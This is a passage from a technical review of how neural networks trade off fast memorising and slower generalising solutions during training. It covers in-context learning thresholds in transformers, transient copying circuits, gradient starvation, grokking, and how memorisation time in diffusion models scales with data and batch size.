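The gate is only an aid to explanation, since the transformer has no separate part that plays this role. The interventions show that changing the circuits' relative speed moves the threshold, but they do not measure how much gradient the losing circuit receives. The losing circuit also cannot always be completely starved of gradient, because between the two thresholds the generalising circuit leads at first but the memorising circuit later replaces it.

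### The upper threshold

That replacement takes longer as K increases. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the jump to 2-Gen until the training loss fell below that of the ideal 2-Gen predictor, which a network can achieve only by memorising. The time grew approximately as

(K₂* − K)^−2,

with K₂* at about 7,000. As K approaches K₂*, the formula goes to infinity. Leaving aside a linear offset in the fit, going from 3,500 chains to 6,000 makes the replacement take about 12 times as long, and going to 6,900 makes it take about 1,200 times as long. Above K₂*, the network should keep the generalising solution however long it trains.

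No finite run can confirm this directly, because a network that has not yet memorised may do so later. The value of 7,000 comes from extrapolating the fitted curve. A memorisation time that rises very steeply but stays finite could look similar over a limited range.

A separate estimate used the share of chains that the network memorises. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 below that of ideal 2-Gen. They fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share it would finally reach. This share began to fall at around 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but both rely on extrapolation, the second first in training time and then in K.

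Total storage would be a serious constraint at the upper threshold. The tables of 7,000 chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, and at 3.5 bits per weight the network could store only about half a bit for each. But memorisation was already incomplete just above 256 chains, where the same calculation gives about 15 bits per probability. Some part of the circuit seems to reach its limit well before the whole network runs out of storage.

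Gibson and colleagues trace this limit mainly to the decoder, the second MLP, which must turn a task vector and the current state into the right probabilities. Recognising the chain is easier, since identifying one of 7,000 chains takes only 13 bits. They built a smaller model of the 2-Mem circuit, in which the first MLP receives pairs of states directly and the model averages their codes. They varied each part and looked for the number of chains at which the model stopped beating ideal 2-Gen on the training chains.

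Adding a second hidden layer to the first MLP hardly changed this number. Removing one of the two hidden layers from the second MLP cut it about tenfold. The threshold also rose approximately exponentially with the length of the task vector when that length was below 100 numbers, the size of a full transition table.

The smaller model is better evidence of which part limits memorisation than of the value of K₂*. The main transformer's second MLP has one hidden layer, and the smaller model's threshold with one hidden layer was only on the order of 100. Because each run stopped after 400,000 steps, a deeper decoder may have memorised more partly by learning faster, as well as by having more capacity, so the comparison does not completely separate capacity from speed.

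### Which view holds at which number of chains

For this network, the two views apply to different ranges of K.

| Number of chains | Course of training after 1-Gen | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, first from single states and then from pairs | Memorising is faster and reaches a lower loss |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises, then memorises | Speed decides which comes first, and the lower loss decides which lasts |
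| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Generalises and stays there | The network can no longer memorise well enough to reach a lower loss |

Differences in learning speed explain the lower threshold, and the evidence includes results from changing learning speed directly. Storage capacity probably explains the upper threshold, although a limit on what the decoder can retrieve fits the results better than a limit on total bits. The values 94 and 7,000 are specific to this network and these chains.

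The two thresholds also help reconcile the earlier experiments. Nguyen and Reddy asked whether copying appears before memorisation removes the error, which corresponds to K₁*. Raventós and colleagues asked whether further training moves a network towards memorising or away from it, which is closer to K₂*. If their networks follow the same inverse-square law, quadrupling the training would only halve the distance between the threshold they observed and the true one. They measured the threshold only to within a factor of two, so they could easily have missed such a small shift.

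## Does the fast solution have to be suppressed, or only outgrown?

Between its two thresholds, the Markov-chain network in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* first generalises and later memorises, although the generalising circuit would still work. A network could stop using a working circuit in three ways. In *outvoting*, the fast circuit stays the same, but another circuit adds larger logits. In *shrinkage*, the fast circuit's weights get smaller until its logits no longer matter. In *reuse*, training turns some parts of the fast circuit into parts of the slower solution.

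A fast-learned circuit can be outweighed by another circuit's larger logits, shrink away, or lose its parts to another solution. All three can produce the same fall in accuracy, but only an outweighed circuit can still determine the network's answer on any input where the other circuit's logits are small.

### Outvoting on familiar and new items

Suppose that copying adds 4 to the logit of the label in the context, and memory adds 8 to the logit of the stored label. With two possible labels, A and B, the outcome depends on the input:

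| Input | Copying | Memory | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and memory agree | 4 for A | 8 for A | 0.99999 |
| Context contradicts memory | 4 for A | 8 for B | 0.02 |
| New item, nothing stored | 4 for A | 0 | 0.98 |

When the copying and recall circuits favor different labels, the network switches from copying to recalling once the recall circuit raises its label's logit above the copied label's, even if the copying circuit is not suppressed. On a new item, the network still copies, because the recall circuit does not raise the logit of any other label.

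Singh and colleagues created this kind of conflict in 2023 with a variant of their ICL test that swapped the labels of two familiar characters. With 12,800 classes and a fixed, pretrained image encoder, accuracy on the swapped labels rose above 50% and then fell. Accuracy on the ordinary ICL test did not visibly decline in the same run. If outvoting is the cause, accuracy on the swapped labels should fall first, because the ordinary test uses the labels 0 and 1, which training had not linked to those characters. But in longer runs, accuracy on the ordinary test falls too, and the table does not explain why.

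### Arbitrary logits for items the network has never seen

Training pushes an MLP's logits towards the right labels only on the training items. Nothing makes its output zero on new items, although the last row of the table relies on the assumption that memory adds nothing there. In an appendix, Nguyen and Reddy assume that a memorising MLP gives each new item a logit of +ξ or −ξ, regardless of the true label, where ξ is the size of its logits on memorised items.

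With ξ = 8 and a copying strength of 4, the logit for the correct label is 12 for half of the new items and −4 for the other half. Accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, although the copying circuit has not changed. A fall to chance accuracy on an ICL test therefore does not prove that the circuit is gone.

The effect is weaker if the MLP's logits vary in size. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 8, copying with strength 4 still gives 69% accuracy. The accuracy rises to 84% with a standard deviation of 4, and to 98% with 2.

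To distinguish outvoting from shrinkage, the experimenter can keep the new item and reverse the label of its copy in the context. If copying is only outvoted and the two circuits' logits add, the reversal changes the total by 8, which is twice the copying strength, whatever the MLP contributes. If copying has shrunk to nothing, the total hardly changes.

### How a weight penalty makes copying fade

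Nguyen and Reddy derive shrinkage from their minimal model, in which an attention layer and an MLP add separate logits. Once the network has learned to copy, nearly all of its attention falls on the matching item, so the attention layer adds about w to the correct logit. If the MLP adds φ, the loss on that item is

ln(1 + e^(−(φ + w))) ≈ e^(−φ) e^(−w),

as long as φ + w is well above zero. Averaging over the K items turns the first factor into c₃ = ⟨e^(−φ)⟩, which measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero. Adding an L2 penalty of strength λ on w alone gives

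loss ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2.

Gradient descent then changes w at the rate

dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw.

The training data push w up and the penalty pulls it down. The two balance when we^w = c₃/λ. The Lambert function W gives the solution to this kind of equation: W(x) is the number that equals x when multiplied by its own exponential. The copying strength therefore settles at

w = W(c₃/λ).

Memorisation is slow, so w has time to follow this balance as c₃ falls. For λ = 0.001:

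| c₃ | Copying strength w | Probability of the correct label on a new item, if the MLP adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Copying fades when c₃ falls to about the size of λ. The MLPs that Nguyen and Reddy trained separately reached values of c₃ below 10^−5, so even a small penalty can be enough to make copying fade.

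The last column also shows that shrinkage alone does not make the answers wrong. A copying strength of 0.57 still favours the correct label on every new item if nothing opposes it. Accuracy falls because the copying circuit has shrunk enough for the MLP's arbitrary logits to outvote it.

In this model, outvoting may even come first. If every memorised item has the same logit φ and new items get +φ or −φ, accuracy on new items drops to chance as soon as φ exceeds w. With λ = 0.001, φ and w are equal at about 2.9, when c₃ is 0.054 and copying still has more than half of its original strength.

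Without the penalty, dw/dt is c₃e^(−w), which is always positive, so w never falls. Nguyen and Reddy conclude that copying is transient only if there is some penalty on the attention layer, however small. That conclusion follows for w, but accuracy on new items could still fall without a penalty if the MLP's arbitrary logits grew larger than w.

Their experiments with the full transformer agree with the derivation. Raising the decay on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner. With very weak decay, ICL did not fade before training ended, and with very strong decay, the network never learned to copy well.

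### The predicted link between two losses

The minimal model also predicts how the loss on the ICL test (new items) relates to the loss on the IWL test (familiar items without a copy in the context). Just after the network learns to copy, its ICL loss is about e^(−w). On the IWL test, attention falls on whichever item is most similar to the target, and that item's label is right half of the time. The loss is almost zero when the label is right and about w when it is wrong, so the average is w/2. Combining the two gives

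IWL loss ≈ −½ ln(ICL loss).

With w = 5, the ICL loss is 0.007 and the IWL loss is 2.5. A network that gave each label a probability of 50% would have a loss of only 0.69, so the copying network gives the wrong label a high probability on many familiar items.

After copying has faded, the two losses change places. The MLP gives familiar items a logit of ξ for the right label, which makes the IWL loss about e^(−ξ). It gives new items +ξ or −ξ at random, which makes the ICL loss about ξ/2. Therefore

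ICL loss ≈ −½ ln(IWL loss).

Nguyen and Reddy compared these formulas with runs of the original transformer in which ICL faded, and the losses followed the predicted curve closely. This supports their assumption that the finished network gives new items large, arbitrary logits.

The match does not show that the copying circuit shrank, because the curve would be almost the same if the circuit kept its strength and ξ outgrew it. Suppose copying stays at strength w while ξ grows well beyond it. The ICL loss is then about (ξ − w)/2 and the IWL loss about ½e^(−(ξ − w)). These values satisfy the same formula except for a constant difference of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

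### Fading without a penalty

On Omniglot, ICL faded in networks trained without weight decay, and an L2 penalty on the whole network preserved it. Kapl and colleagues reproduced the fading, also without weight decay. The shrinkage that Nguyen and Reddy derived requires a penalty, so it cannot have caused the fading in these runs.

ICL also lasted longer with weight decay on the MLP layers alone, which is easier to reconcile with the minimal model. In that model, weight decay on the MLP would limit memorisation, so c₃ would not fall far enough for copying to fade. With weight decay on all parameters, the outcome depends on which circuit needs less weight. Nguyen and Reddy add that the effect of weight decay on each circuit is hard to separate in a real transformer, where the attention output may pass through the MLP before it reaches the logits.

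Limited width is one possible cause of fading without a penalty. Both circuits must represent their results in the same 64 numbers at each position, so storing more labels could disturb the signals that copying needs. The gentler decline in wider networks fits this idea. But ICL accuracy would also fall if those signals shrank, and the width experiments did not measure whether the signals were disturbed or had shrunk.

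Another possibility is a gate like the one proposed for the Markov-chain network, in which a larger share for memory leaves a smaller share for copying, even without a penalty. Every attention head contains a small version of such a gate, because its attention weights must add up to one, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others.

The optimiser may also matter. Nguyen and Reddy used plain stochastic gradient descent, while Singh and colleagues and Kapl and colleagues used Adam. Adam rescales its steps, which could let memorisation continue after copying has made the loss very small. Small random updates could also damage a copying circuit that the training data no longer reinforce. The experiments also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them does not isolate the optimiser's effect. Singh and colleagues suggested testing other optimisers but did not do so.

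Induction heads cannot explain every case of transience, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes it in a one-layer transformer that never forms one. If the general solution is only an unfinished version of the memorising one, as Turnbull and Simon argue, further training changes the answers on new tasks without any circuit having to shrink or change its role.

### Attention heads that serve both solutions

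The clearest evidence for reuse comes from the two-layer transformer in which Singh and colleagues saw ICL give way to the hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had eight attention heads per layer, and each training sequence contained two labelled images and a query.

They tested which strategy dominated by swapping the two labels in the context. The network at first answered with the label next to the matching image, and later with the label it had stored during training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance gradually shifted.

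For ICL, the network used an induction head, in which layer 1 connected each label to the image before it and layer 2 found and copied the matching label. After the switch, the layer-2 heads still found and copied a label, but the layer-1 heads attended to the label itself instead of the image before it.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training. When they put the final layer 2 into every earlier checkpoint, ICL rose and fell as it had in the original network, except during the initial plateau. When they instead fixed layer 1 at one checkpoint and took the rest of the network from later ones, the behaviour stayed almost as it had been at the earlier checkpoint. The switch from ICL to the hybrid strategy therefore happened mainly in layer 1.

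The hybrid strategy still relied on layer 1. It normally reached 98.7% accuracy when the network had to choose between the two labels in the context, where chance was 50%. Accuracy fell to 57.5% when Singh and colleagues removed layer 1's contribution to where the layer-2 heads could find labels (their *keys*), and to 59.3% when they removed its contribution to what those heads passed on (their *values*). A one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy just as well, so the task does not require this dependence on layer 1.

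Sharing also helped ICL appear. When labels changed from sequence to sequence, so only ICL could work, the network stayed on a long plateau. It learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the final layer 2 from a network that had switched to the hybrid strategy. Layer 2 from a network trained only on sequences that require the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training.

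The mathematical model contains separate terms for sharing and suppression. The vectors **b** and **c** belong to both solutions, like the heads in layer 2, while **a** belongs only to ICL and **d** only to the hybrid strategy. The loss includes a competition term proportional to |**a**|²|**d**|², which is large only when both **a** and **d** are large. As **d** grows, this term pushes **a** back to zero.

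Without the competition term, **a** would not have to disappear. The gradient that trains **a** is proportional to the slow solution's remaining loss, so once the slow solution is perfect, the gradient is zero and **a** stops changing. Competition is enough to produce the observed rise and fall in the model, but the model does not explain where the competition comes from. One plausible source is the limit on each head's total attention, since a layer-1 head cannot attend fully to both the label and the image before it.

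Reuse was less orderly when Singh and colleagues added MLPs and trained on 12,800 classes with five images each. ICL faded and later came back, so they did not claim to know which solution those networks would finally settle on.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) show that sharing a component can also influence which of several copying circuits a network forms. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. The first two circuits need layer 1 to attend to the previous item, so progress on one helps the other. The third needs layer 2 to do this, and it competes with both. When the circuits were mapped by starting weights, the boundaries between competing circuits were sharp, while the boundary between the two that share layer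 1 was gradual.

### What keeps the slow solution learning

Any explanation of how the slow solution eventually takes over must include why it keeps improving after the fast one has made the loss small. In *gradient starvation*, the slow solution stops improving instead. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case where two features both identify a class perfectly, but one appears in every example of the class and the other only in some. A network learns the more frequent feature first, which removes most of the gradient for the rarer one, so its predictions are uncertain when only the rarer feature is present.

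In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the groups slightly, so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between them. The network now relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and switching to Adam did not change this.

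They also proved a version of the effect for a simplified network that is linear in its weights. If two features differ in strength and the training examples link their learning, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. Because this holds at the end of training, starvation can be permanent. Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits. This stops the strong feature from producing ever larger logits and leaves some loss for the weaker feature to reduce. In the example with two curved groups, it restored the curved boundary.

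In a transformer, the size of the effect depends on how many training examples the first solution handles. Musat and colleagues derived this for a two-layer attention-only transformer in which IWL comes first. A fraction f_r of the queries involve rare items that the network cannot memorise, and in a fraction f_v of the others the context contradicts the stored answer. Once IWL is in place, it multiplies the gradient on ICL by approximately

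f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v.

If both fractions are 0.1, ICL keeps 19% of its gradient. If both are zero, memory can answer every query and the formula gives zero. Only small correction terms remain, one of which shrinks as the stored answers become more certain.

On Omniglot the order is reversed, and copying can answer every training query. If copying left no gradient for memorisation, ICL would be permanent. But copying may still leave enough loss to prevent this, because drawings of the same character don't match perfectly, and Adam may compensate for a weak gradient. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the penalty on copying also leaves more loss for memorisation to reduce.

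In the minimal model, the penalty that weakens copying can also give memorisation more than ten times as much signal. Early in memorisation, c₃ is close to 1. Without a penalty, dw/dt = e^(−w), so starting from w = 0 gives w = ln(1 + t) and a remaining loss of 1/(1 + t). The total signal available to the MLP between times 100 and 10,000, measured as the loss added up over time, is about 4.6. With λ = 0.001, w stops growing at 5.25 and the loss from the training data stays at λw, or about 0.005, so the total over the same period is a little over 50.

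One experiment suggests that starvation was weak in the two-layer Omniglot network. Singh and colleagues stopped ICL from forming by preventing the layer-1 heads from attending to the previous item, and the hybrid strategy still developed at nearly the usual speed. It should have developed much faster if ICL had been taking away most of its gradient. But ICL also builds the layer-2 heads that the hybrid strategy uses, so losing that help may have offset some of the speedup.

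### The clean-up phase in grokking

In grokking, the fast solution is memorisation. It produces arbitrary logits on new items, which delays good performance on them but does not prevent it permanently. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied this process in a small transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay, and divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and *clean-up*.

Nanda and colleagues could separate the two solutions because the general method uses only a few frequencies to represent the numbers. Keeping only these frequencies in the output shows how well the general circuit works alone, and removing them shows how well the network can answer the training examples without it. During circuit formation, the general circuit improved and the network increasingly relied on it for the training examples, but the loss on unseen sums stayed high. During clean-up, that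 loss fell suddenly and the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. They concluded that weight decay was removing the memorising parts.

The clean-up phase is good evidence that the memorising circuit shrinks in a network trained with weight decay, but it does not show that grokking requires this. If the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 8, the network will switch to the right answer when the general circuit's logit for it grows from 4 to 12, even if the memorising circuit does not shrink. Such growth could explain grokking in networks whose total weight norm rises. Weight decay makes the switch easier because it shrinks the memorising circuit, so the general circuit's logit does not have to grow as large.

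### Ablations that would tell the three events apart

An *ablation* removes part of a network, or replaces its output with an average over many inputs, and measures how the answers change. The following table gives the results to expect late in training, after a memorising circuit appears to have replaced a copying one.

| Change to the network | Outvoting | Shrinkage | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the stored labels | Copying returns at full strength | Copying is weak or absent | Copying does not return |
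| Amplify the parts that used to copy | Copying returns | Copying returns if any of it is left | Copying does not return |
| Remove the parts that used to copy | Training answers hardly change | Training answers hardly change | Training answers get much worse |

The ablations need to cover many checkpoints, because a circuit may stop determining the output when labels conflict while it is still intact, then shrink once the training data no longer support it. At each checkpoint, the experimenter should measure accuracy on conflicting labels and on new items separately, along with the change in logits when the label in the context is reversed.

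If a transformer's copying circuit also passes through the MLP, deleting the whole MLP to remove the stored labels would break both solutions. Replacing only the part of the MLP's input that identifies the item would be more precise. Swapping single layers between checkpoints, as Singh and colleagues did, can then show where the change happened.

The experimenter should also avoid retraining the network after an ablation. When Singh and colleagues disabled the three layer-1 heads that had supported copying and retrained the network from the same starting weights, ICL still appeared, only slightly later, because other heads formed the circuit instead.

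## How the crossover time depends on the amount of data

More training data gives a network more to memorise. This delays the crossover if the network generalises first and memorises later, but makes it happen earlier if the network memorises first, as in grokking.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For each noisy image, the network learns the *score*, the direction of change that makes the image more probable. When little noise is left, the score with the lowest loss on a finite training set points towards the nearest training image. A model that computed this score exactly could only reproduce its training images. Memorisation is therefore the asymptotically preferred solution, as long as the network has enough weights for it.

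Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long memorisation takes on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, which they converted to greyscale and shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. They trained networks with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 images. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and compared them with the training set. They counted an image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

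Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. Copies of training images first appeared after about 300n steps, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images. A network trained on 1,024 images produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million steps. For 32,768 images, 300n is about 9.8 million steps, and the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million.

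The generalisation time is therefore constant, and the memorisation time is proportional to n. The two are equal at about 330 images. With more images than that, the network generates good new images for a period.

Above a larger, model-dependent number of images, the network should never memorise, because it has too few weights to represent the memorising score. Bonnaire and colleagues measured the smallest training set for which the network produced no copies after a given amount of training, not the limit itself. This size grew as they extended training to three and then eight times as long as generalisation takes. They expect it to level off at the limit.

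### Why the memorisation time is proportional to n

The linear law also appears in a simpler network that can be analysed exactly. It has one hidden layer of p neurons with random input weights, and training changes only the output weights. The hidden neurons act as p fixed features, so, as in linear regression, the time to learn along each eigenvector of the features' correlation matrix is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue λ.

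Suppose that the data have d dimensions, that n is much larger than d, and that p is much larger than n. The eigenvalues then form three groups:

- About d of them are large, of order p/d, and do not depend on n. The network learns the general solution along their eigenvectors.
- About n of them, one for each training example, are close to v²p/n. (The number v² depends on the noise level and on the neurons' activation function.) The network memorises along their eigenvectors.
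- The rest affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

In suitable units, the timescale for an eigenvalue λ is (p/d)/(Δλ), where Δ is the variance of the added noise. In the first group, p/d cancels and leaves a time of order 1/Δ, which does not depend on n. In the second group,

τ_mem ≈ (p/d) / (Δ × v²p/n) = n / (dΔv²).

The number of features cancels and n remains, so the memorisation time is proportional to n.

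The law is accurate only while p is much larger than n. At low noise, the smallest eigenvalue in the second group is closer to v²(√(p/n) − 1)². If n quadruples, so that p/n falls from 16 to 4, this eigenvalue falls by a factor of nine, and memorisation takes about nine times as long. When n exceeds p, the network has too few features to memorise the training set.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) gives a related argument for a broader class of models with fixed features. At low noise, the memorised part of the score consists of small regions, one around each training example, where the score points towards that example. Each region holds 1/n of the training data, so gradient descent receives about 1/n as much signal for it as for a pattern that all examples share. The paper derives a lower bound on the memorisation time that is proportional to n. In simulations,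 networks with one hidden layer followed the predicted scaling, even when initialised so that their features could change during training.

### The same law on other data

Favero and colleagues also tested the law on much larger networks. They trained models with about 0.5 billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. They defined the memorisation time as the point where the gap between validation loss and training loss passed a fixed threshold. When they fitted a power of n to this time, the exponent was close to 1. A fit to training sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the memorisation time for 16,384 images to within 12%.

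The exponent was also close to 1 for a text model with 165 million weights, which learned to fill in hidden characters on training sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, each 256 characters long. Memorisation time also grew linearly with the size of the training set for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, fine-tuned on up to 8,192 captioned images.

In another experiment, two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Before memorisation, they produced nearly identical faces. Afterwards, each model's images moved towards its own training set. The early solution therefore depended very little on which faces the model had seen.

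Even when the generalisation time is constant, a small training set may not be enough to learn everything. To study this, Favero and colleagues used an artificial grammar, the *random hierarchy model*. Each string starts as a single symbol and expands through L levels. At each level, every symbol turns into s new symbols according to one of m equally likely rules for that symbol. With three levels, two new symbols per rule, 16 possible symbols and four rules per symbol, the grammar produces 262,144 different strings of eight symbols.

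Earlier work had shown that a diffusion model needs about v × m^(ℓ+1) strings to learn the rules up to level ℓ, where v is the number of symbols and level 1 is the most local. The number of training steps needed is proportional to the number of strings. For the grammar above, learning all three levels takes about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 strings.

With fewer strings than that, the model produced valid strings only when it began to copy. With 16,384 strings, more than 85% of its output was valid before copying began, so it had learned the grammar. Memorisation again began at a time proportional to the number of training strings.

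A deeper grammar, with five levels and three rules per symbol, gave an intermediate result. The formula gives 144, 432, 1,296, 3,888 and 11,664 strings for levels 1 to 5. A model trained on 1,024 strings learned the first two levels, but its errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only once it was copying training strings. Stopping before memorisation would have avoided the copies, but the generated strings would have been correct only locally. In this task, more data therefore delays memorisation and lets the network learn more of the general solution first.

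### Batch size and learning rate

Changing the training settings can make a diffusion model reach the crossover earlier or later on the same data. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained image models on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs and varied one setting at a time. They counted memorisation as starting when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss.

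The number of steps to this point was proportional to n and inversely proportional to the batch size, for batches of 16 to 128 images. A higher learning rate also made memorisation start sooner, but less than proportionally. Once memorisation had begun, the share of copies rose more slowly when the training set was larger.

The generalisation time was harder to identify than the memorisation time because the distance between the generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again. This happened whether Marion and Wu compared the generated images with training or test photographs. The measured generalisation time would therefore depend on whether one used the first or the second fall. Marion and Wu could not explain the rise and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs.

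### More than one memorisation time

The simple law treats all training examples alike. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the random-feature calculation to data with two classes that can differ in size, variance and the distance of their centres from the origin.

Nicoletti and colleagues distinguish the start of memorisation, which corresponds to the largest eigenvalue in the memorising group, from its completion, which corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue of all. In the first stage, the model forms a region around each training example from which denoising leads back to that example. In the second, it makes small corrections within these regions. The completion time scales inversely with the noise level, so it is extremely long when the noise is low. They expect that experiments will rarely reach it, because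 memorisation would already appear complete when measured by counting copies.

The two classes also have different memorisation times. Variance has the largest effect, and the model usually generalises on the higher-variance class first and also memorises it first. The number of examples can reverse this order. The model takes longer to generalise on a class with few examples but less time to memorise it. Rebalancing the data to bring the two generalisation times together therefore moves the memorisation times apart.

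They tested the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the class with the lowest variance, with each of the nine other classes and trained a model on 8,000 pictures from each pair. They recorded when a third of the generated pictures in each class were copies. Partner classes with higher variance tended to reach this level further ahead of the sneakers. Increasing a partner's share of the training data generally reduced its lead, as the theory predicts. The agreement is only qualitative, because the gaps in the real models and in the random-feature model were on different scales.

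A single value of n can therefore give a misleading memorisation time for mixed data. A model may already copy pictures from one class while still generating new ones in another.

### Grokking: more data shortens the wait

In grokking, the crossover time is the generalisation time. Power and colleagues measured how it depends on the share of examples used for training. The network's task was to combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible equations.

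When networks were trained on between 25% and 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore made it about five to eight times as long. In this range, the time to generalise is roughly proportional to n^(−10), where n is the number of training equations. The networks still generalised almost perfectly in the end. Memorisation time changed much less, staying between 10³ and 10⁴ steps, and tended to be shorter with less data.

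The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues gives a reason for the longer wait. Just above the critical dataset size, generalising needs only slightly smaller weights than memorising. This difference might be proportional to D − D_crit, where D is the number of examples, and the network might move towards the generalising solution at a speed proportional to the difference. The wait would then be ten times as long at 1.1 × D_crit as at 2 × D_crit, and infinite at D_crit. Varma and colleagues did not derive such a law, but the very late switch in one of their networks near the critical size fits it.

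Power and colleagues described the growth as exponential, which would make the wait finite at every dataset size. The two forms differ most near the critical size, where many runs end before the network has generalised. We cannot tell from these runs whether the network would have switched later or never. The same problem affects the upper threshold of the Markov-chain network.

The critical share of the data also depends on the task. Varma and colleagues found the partial cases on addition modulo 113 using training sets with 12–16% of all sums, a far smaller share than Power and colleagues needed for permutations.

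### The laws compared

All the studies in the table measured time in training steps. The last column converts their results to passes through the data. An exponent of 1 means the time is proportional to the amount of data.

| Study | Learned first | Time measured | Exponent in steps | Exponent in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnaire and colleagues, fixed batch size | General solution | First copies | 1 | 0 |
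| Bonnaire and colleagues, whole training set in each batch | General solution | First copies | 1 | 1 |
| Favero and colleagues, images and text | General solution | Validation loss exceeds training loss | About 1 | About 0 |
| Marion and Wu | General solution | Test loss exceeds training loss | 1 | 0 |
| Nguyen and Reddy, MLP alone | Memorising only | Memorisation of K items | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Gibson and colleagues | General solution | Training loss falls below the general solution's | None: (7,000 − K)^−2 | None: every sequence is new |
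| Power and colleagues, 25–30% of the data | Memorising solution | 99% accuracy on unseen items | About −10 | About −11 |

### Steps and passes

One pass through n examples in batches of B takes n/B steps, so

passes = steps × B/n.

With a fixed batch size, converting steps to passes divides the time by n and lowers the exponent by one. A memorisation time proportional to n in steps becomes constant in passes. For the CelebA networks, with 512 images in each batch, the figures are:

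| Images | Steps to generalise | Passes to generalise | Steps to memorise | Passes to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 307,000 | 154,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 2.5 million | 154,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 1,560 | 9.8 million | 154,000 |

More data delays memorisation when time is measured in training steps, but when time is measured in passes over the data, it makes generalisation come sooner and does not change when memorisation happens. The ratio of the two times and the order in which the solutions appear are the same in both units.

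The constant number of passes does not mean that memorisation depends only on how often the network sees each image. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by putting the whole training set into every batch, so that after any number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. Memorisation time still grew in proportion to n for training sets of 128 to 512 faces. It did the same on simple artificial data with up to 4,096 examples, with both Adam and plain gradient descent.

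This result follows because the gradient is an average over the batch. With n training images and a batch size of B, each image in a batch contributes 1/B of the gradient, but a given image appears in only a fraction B/n of the batches. Its average contribution is 1/n per step for any batch size, including the full batch. The number of steps needed to memorise an image should therefore be proportional to n and independent of the batch size.

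Marion and Wu's batch-size result contradicts the last part of this prediction. In their runs, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps to memorisation. If that relation held for all batch sizes up to the full dataset, the number of steps with full batches would not depend on n, contrary to what Bonnaire and colleagues observed. Favero and colleagues found that memorisation took almost the same number of steps with small and full batches, though in networks with one hidden layer.

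Adam may account for part of the disagreement. It divides its steps by the size of the gradients. Noise from small batches inflates that size, so larger batches allow larger steps in the useful direction. The usual estimate is that this speeds up learning by a factor of at most the square root of the batch size. None of the three studies compared both optimisers on small and full batches in the same image model, so the effect of batch size remains unsettled.

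### Training that sees each item once

With a large dataset, training can often stop after a single pass, which takes n/B steps. The CelebA networks needed about 154,000 passes to start copying. If the memorisation time continues to grow linearly with n, a single pass would never bring such a network to the crossover, however large the dataset, because the length of the pass also grows linearly with n. The pass would still have to be long enough for the network to generalise. If that takes 100,000 steps at 512 images a step, the dataset would need about 51 million images.

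This conclusion assumes that no image appears twice. If one image occurs r times in a dataset of n images, it contributes about r/n of the gradient, so the network should memorise it after about 300n/r steps. In a set of 32,768 images, the network would memorise an image that occurs 100 times after about 98,000 steps. It could then start copying that image at about the time it learned to generate good new ones, and about a hundred times sooner than it copied the others. This estimate extrapolates from the averaging argument, and the experiments above did not test it.

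Parts of the data can also recur when whole examples do not. On Omniglot, for example, the network memorised characters and labels that recurred across sequences. The relevant amount of data for this task is the number of characters and drawings, because the number of sequences grows with every training step.

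## How model size changes the race

A larger network usually memorises a given training set sooner than a small one, and it often learns the general solution sooner too. Extra size can therefore move the crossover in either direction, depending on which of the two learning times falls faster and which solution is learned first.

### Timing the two solutions separately

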